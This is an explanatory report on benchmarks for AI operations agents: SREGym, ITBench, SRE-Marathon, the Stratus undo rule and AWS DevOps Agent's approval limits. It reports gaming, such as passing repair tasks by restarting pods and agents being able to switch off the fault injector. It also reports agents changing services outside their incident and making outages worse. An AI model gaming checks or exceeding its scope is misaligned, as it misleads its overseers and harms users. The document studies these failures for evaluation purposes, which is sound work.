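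*STRATUS* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which part of an application had started with the wrong program file. All its pods were running, but 115 of the agent's 117 test requests failed. The agent then found the error and corrected the setting, and the next 120 requests all succeeded. If it had checked only whether the pods were running, it would have stopped before finding the error.

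Operations agents spend most of their work inspecting systems. In *SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026), agents ran about 19 to 28 read-only commands before their first change.

### AIOpsLab, ITBench and SREGym

All three benchmarks run a small application on Kubernetes, introduce a fault and test how an agent handles it. *RIVA* used AIOpsLab for its experiment with faulty tools.

| | Environment | Faults | Scoring |
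|---|---|---|---|
| AIOpsLab | Applications made of many small services, with simulated users | Mostly in the application, such as a wrong port | Separate tasks for detecting, locating, explaining and repairing a fault; diagnoses must match fixed labels |
| ITBench | Similar, with further tasks in security compliance and cost control | Mostly in the application | Diagnoses compared with a map of how the failure spreads; repairs judged mainly by whether alerts stop |
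| SREGym | Five applications, with unrelated disturbances if the tester wants them | From disk errors to wrong settings, sometimes several at once | A language model answers nine questions about the diagnosis; a program checks that the fault is gone and the system healthy |

Early scores were low. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026) gives 13.8% for the first agents on ITBench's SRE tasks. Clark and colleagues' results on SREGym's 90 problems are much better. They ran each problem three times, using two coding agents (Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex) and Stratus, the agent from Chen and colleagues' paper:

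| Agent and model | Correct diagnosis | Successful repair | Both | Both, with disturbances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.6 | 72.6% | 75.6% | 60.7% | 53.7% |
| Stratus, Sonnet 4.6 | 61.5% | 78.5% | 54.8% | 39.6% |
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 70.0% | 63.7% | 53.3% | 45.9% |
| Stratus, Kimi K2.5 | 40.4% | 40.4% | 27.4% | 26.7% |

The disturbances were harmless events such as a pod restarting. Agents tended to treat the first oddity they found as the cause, and some then dismissed real evidence because it didn't fit that explanation.

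Clark and colleagues conclude that agents do much worse on the kinds of failure that are new in SREGym, such as faulty disks. Without disturbances, Claude Code got both parts right 60.8% of the time on problems from the older benchmarks and 28.2% of the time on the new kinds. With disturbances, however, the figures were 52.0% and 48.7%. Only 13 problems are of the new kinds, so the size of the gap is uncertain. Still, in three runs each on the disk example, Stratus and Claude Code blamed the application every time and never proposed examining the disk.

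Agents also repaired between 22% and 62% of the failures they had misdiagnosed, depending on the agent and the disturbances. Some recognised a familiar symptom and applied the usual remedy, while others kept trying until a fix worked. Without disturbances, Stratus with Sonnet 4.6 needed an average of 3.8 attempts after a wrong diagnosis and 1.9 after a correct one. In a real system, every extra attempt is another change, and somebody has to reverse the changes that didn't help.

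Some successes on the older benchmarks did not require diagnosing the fault. Clark and colleagues report that a simple loop that restarts pods passes 8 of ITBench's 18 repair problems, because a restart clears the alert and happens to remove the artificial fault. In both older benchmarks, an agent can also find the program that injects the faults and turn it off. Clark and colleagues are promoting a rival benchmark, but some of them also worked on the older two, which makes their criticism more credible.

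### Ninety minutes of overlapping faults

In *SRE-Marathon*, Tian, Bai and colleagues (2026) tested agents on a continuous stream of problems. They kept one application running for 90 minutes and injected about 60 faults during the first hour, with around six active at a time. Some faults arrived as ordinary code or configuration changes that had passed their tests. The agent started work every two minutes, had 110 seconds each time, and learned about faults only through alerts.

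For each fault, an agent earned a third of a point for grouping the alerts correctly, another third for then finding the cause, and the final third for then repairing it. The final score was the average multiplied by 100. Attempting a forbidden operation, such as reading a protected password, would have halved the score. The best score was 41.3, and a fixed list of rules that used no language model came second with 33.5.

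No method repaired more than 2.4% of the faults in time. The pace explains much of this, since each fault lasted only four to twelve minutes. In shorter runs where faults stayed until the end, one of the agents repaired 50% of the faults when there were five and 18% when there were ten, compared with 0.6% in the full test. The models, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, were also cheap and not the strongest available.

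Tian and colleagues also measured harm to users by comparing slow and failed requests with those in a run where nobody intervened. With Kimi K2.5, five of the nine agents left users worse off than if nobody had intervened. With GPT-5.6 Luna, only one did, by less than 1%. An operations agent can therefore make an outage worse even when it obeys every rule. However, each comparison used only one recorded run without an agent.

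### STRATUS and the rule for undoing changes

Chen and colleagues designed Stratus to prevent this kind of harm. It has four agents: two that can only read, one that makes changes and one that undoes them. Before making changes, Stratus records the system's state and calculates a severity score:

severity = *w*₁ × alerts + *w*₂ × broken service guarantees + *w*₃ × unhealthy machines

The weights are positive numbers, and severity counts as infinite if the whole system is down. The agent then runs a plan of up to 20 commands. If severity has not risen after the plan runs, the changes stay. Otherwise the undo agent reverses them, starting with the latest.

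Severity may rise during a plan. In one of the paper's examples, an upgrade first stops the old program, which raises severity from 15 to 22. Starting the new program then lowers it to 11, and the upgrade stays. If the new program is faulty, severity rises from 15 to 24 and then to 30, and the undo agent brings it back to 15.

Chen and colleagues prove that, between plans, severity never exceeds its level at the start of the incident, because each plan either does not raise severity or leaves the system as it was. The proof assumes that only one agent makes changes at a time and that undoing a plan restores the earlier state exactly.

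They tested the rule with GPT-4o, a 2024 model, so the success rates are now mainly of historical interest. The comparison between versions of Stratus is more useful:

| Version | AIOpsLab problems repaired, out of 13 | ITBench problems repaired, out of 18 |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 2 | 2 |
| Several attempts, no undo | 3 | 9 |
| Several attempts, with undo | 9 | 9 |

On AIOpsLab, undoing failed attempts made a large difference, although 13 problems is a small sample. Chen and colleagues think failed repairs made the system steadily harder to fix. On ITBench, undoing failed attempts made no difference, because Stratus solved eight problems by restarting pods. Its 50% success rate there, compared with 9.2% for ITBench's own agent, is therefore weak evidence of its skill at repairs.

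The undo agent can restore settings, but it can't restore everything. Stratus doesn't allow agents to delete a namespace (a named group of resources in Kubernetes), and it moves files to a backup disk instead of deleting them. Chen and colleagues concede that application data and interactions with outside systems are harder to restore. If a bad setting makes a shop charge customers twice for three minutes, restoring the setting doesn't refund them. It also doesn't recall an e-mail or make a leaked password secret again.

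Stratus lets only one of its agents make changes at a time, but this rule doesn't cover engineers or other programs. If an engineer or an autoscaler changes a setting while a plan is running, undoing the plan could overwrite that change with an older value, much as the delayed Enactor did at DynamoDB.

### Repairs that pass the check and still do harm

The severity score counts only three things, so a system can deteriorate in other ways while every repair passes. Suppose an agent handles five incidents over a few months. The company starts with ten spare machines and three programs that can read customer data, and each alert counts as one point:

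| Incident | Agent's repair | Severity | Spare machines | Programs that can read customer data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A report can't open a file | Lets it read all storage | 1 → 0 | 10 | 4 |
| The shop runs out of memory | Doubles its memory | 1 → 0 | 7 | 4 |
| A support tool can't reach the database | Removes a network rule | 1 → 0 | 7 | 9 |
| Search runs out of memory | Doubles its memory | 1 → 0 | 4 | 9 |
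| Orders pile up in a queue | Runs more copies of the program | 1 → 0 | 1 | 9 |

Every repair solves the problem, so the undo agent never has to act. But now the company can lose only one machine before some programs have nowhere to run, and an intruder who takes over any of nine programs can read customer data.

Adding the last column to the score wouldn't necessarily help. If each alert counts for five points and each program with access counts for one, the first repair lowers the score by four. The third removes one alert but adds five programs, so the score doesn't change and Stratus would keep the repair. A separate limit, such as "no more than four programs may read customer data", would work better because clearing an alert can't make up for exceeding it. Stratus also measures severity again at the start of each incident, so it wouldn't detect a slow decline from the first day.

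Chen and colleagues recognise part of this, warning that without the undo rule, side effects that don't immediately trigger an alert "may go undetected". But when the repair succeeds, the rule doesn't detect them either. It removes them only if something else causes Stratus to undo the plan that produced them.

### What AWS DevOps Agent may do

Cloud providers sell their own operations agents, including AWS DevOps Agent and Microsoft's Azure SRE Agent. AWS's product could at first only investigate and propose repairs. On 25 August 2026, AWS let it make changes too. Takayama (2026), in *I tried executing a mitigation plan using resource change operations*, tried this out a few days later and quotes AWS's rules:

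| Question | AWS's answer |
|---|---|
| What may the agent read? | Whatever its read-only role allows, and customers can add to that |
| What may it propose? | A plan for repairing the fault |
| What may it change? | Only what AWS's list of supported operations includes, in accounts where the customer has set up a second role for changes |
| What needs approval? | Every change |
| What does it refuse even with approval? | Deleting resources, altering the caps on permissions, and handing a role to another service |

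The role for changes sets the maximum permissions the agent can receive. When a person approves a change, AWS issues temporary credentials that cover only that operation on those resources. PocketOS's token lacked this kind of limit. Because the credentials come from the agent's role, AWS's audit log should also show the change under that role instead of an engineer's name.

Takayama ran two of AWS's demonstration scenarios. In one, somebody had deleted the firewall rule that let an application connect to its database. The agent worked out the repair but couldn't carry it out, because adding a firewall rule wasn't on the list of supported actions. In the other, a network route was missing. The agent asked for approval, added the route, and the application recovered. These tests independently confirm that approval and the supported list work in a simple case, but nearly all the other evidence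 about the limits comes from AWS. Takayama didn't try to make the agent delete anything, and two demonstrations are too few to estimate a success rate.

Both the customer and AWS can widen those limits. AWS's *AIDevOpsAgentActionsPolicy* (2026) is a ready-made set of permissions for the role that makes changes. According to AWS, the first version named the permitted operations one by one, such as resizing a group of servers or editing an alarm. AWS edited it on 19 August, and the version Takayama saw allows everything except account and identity services. A role with this policy automatically gets the current version, so AWS can widen a customer's limits without the customer editing anything. This edit probably affected few people, since AWS hadn't yet released the feature. The supported list and the approvals still apply. A customer who wants fixed limits can write their own policy.

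AWS edits the read-only permissions too. Classmethod's *I investigated the IAM permissions of DevOps Agent as of July 2026* (2026) found that they were on their ninth version, with recent additions for billing data and network connections. The right to approve may also spread further within the customer's company than intended. AWS's *DevOps Agent IAM permissions* lists a single permission for approving a repair plan and for cancelling an investigation, so a manager who wants junior staff to cancel investigations may also let them approve repair plans.

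The ban on deletion would have prevented the worst damage in the previous section's incidents, but it means a person has to remember to delete anything the agent creates for temporary use. The agent also changes the cloud account directly, so if Terraform manages the network in Takayama's second scenario, the new route is an out-of-band change. Somebody then has to copy it into the Terraform files or use a tool like NSync. Daily use of the agent could also lead to approval fatigue.

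A buyer comparing AWS DevOps Agent with Azure SRE Agent should find out the same things about both, including whether the vendor can change the agent's limits on its own. The survey *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (2026) sensibly recommends giving an agent more authority only after tests at that higher level show that it restores service with acceptable side effects.

### Do the benchmarks measure accumulation?

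Tian and colleagues point out that earlier benchmarks for operations agents start from a clean environment, give the agent one incident and stop when it submits an answer. Mistakes therefore can't add up from one incident to the next.

| | Incident tasks in AIOpsLab, ITBench and SREGym | SRE-Marathon |
|---|---|---|
| Length | One incident | 90 minutes |
| Harm to users during the run | Not in the main scores | Measured |
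| Changes to services unrelated to the incident | Not in the main scores | Measured |
| Leftover resources | Not scored | Not scored |
| Added permissions | Not scored | Not scored |
| Changes missing from the files | Not scored | Not scored |

SRE-Marathon usefully measures unrelated changes. When one agent ran on GPT-5.6 Luna, 35% of its actions affected services outside the incident it was working on. But the measure counts an excessive change to the right service as acceptable. Of the 700 faults in the catalogue, 42 involve failed authorisation, where an agent might grant too much access. None of the agent's 19 tools is for granting access, so the test can't show whether it would do so.

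Other projects measure parts of the problem. *ANI-Gamut* (2026) tests for damage to neighbouring customers when agents configure a shared network. Its agents gave up on tasks instead of harming the neighbours, but this was a pilot with 4 to 20 runs per setting, and the network already kept customers apart. *StarHarness* (2026) describes EnterpriseOps-Gym, which checks whether agents leave correct records in ServiceNow, the change-tracking product, but doesn't test how they run infrastructure. *Beyond Task Completion* (2025) warns that cloud agents can appear to do well while violating policies or skipping checks.

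No published test appears to put one or more agents through months of successive tasks in one environment. Tests of that length are needed because accumulation depends both on how much each task leaves behind and on how much of what earlier tasks left is removed. Suppose an agent leaves an average of 0.2 unnecessary permissions behind per task. If nobody removes any, there will be 200 after 1,000 tasks. If the agent also removes 1% of the existing ones during each task, the number levels off at about 20, because 1% of 20 is 0.2. A benchmark that resets the system after every task can measure the 0.2 but not the 1%, so its results can't show whether the total will be 20 or 200.

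### A test that would run for months

The test could use a simulated company with a web shop, a cloud account and Terraform files. Over six simulated months, the agent would receive about 1,000 incidents and routine requests in a fixed order. Some requests would have an end date, such as access for a supplier until Friday. Other permissions would be needed only once, such as for the year-end accounts, so that an agent couldn't score well by deleting everything that looked unused.

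The designers know what each task requires, so after every simulated week they could count:

- permissions and resources that no current task needs
- differences between the Terraform files, the state file and the cloud account
- spare capacity, and alarms that somebody has weakened or switched off
- violations of whole-state properties, such as "no machine the supplier can log in to can connect to the database".

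At the end, the designers would switch off a machine, roll back an old change and log in with a stolen password, to see how much damage each caused. These tests would reveal latent misconfigurations that the weekly counts had missed.

The same agent should also do each task in a clean copy of the original system. If it grants too much access equally often in both versions, ordinary errors are just adding up over the long run. If it does so more often in the old, cluttered system, earlier changes are making later work worse. A third version could divide the tasks among several agents that don't share a memory, and a fourth could give a sample of the tasks to human engineers.

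Each version would need several runs, because one agent's scores on a single SRE-Marathon application ranged from 7.3 to 20.1 depending on the random order of faults. Repeated runs would still be affordable. Stratus took about 14 minutes and $0.88 per repair problem on AIOpsLab, so 1,000 such tasks would take nine and a half days and cost about $880. Building a convincing company, with records of what every permission is for, would probably cost more.
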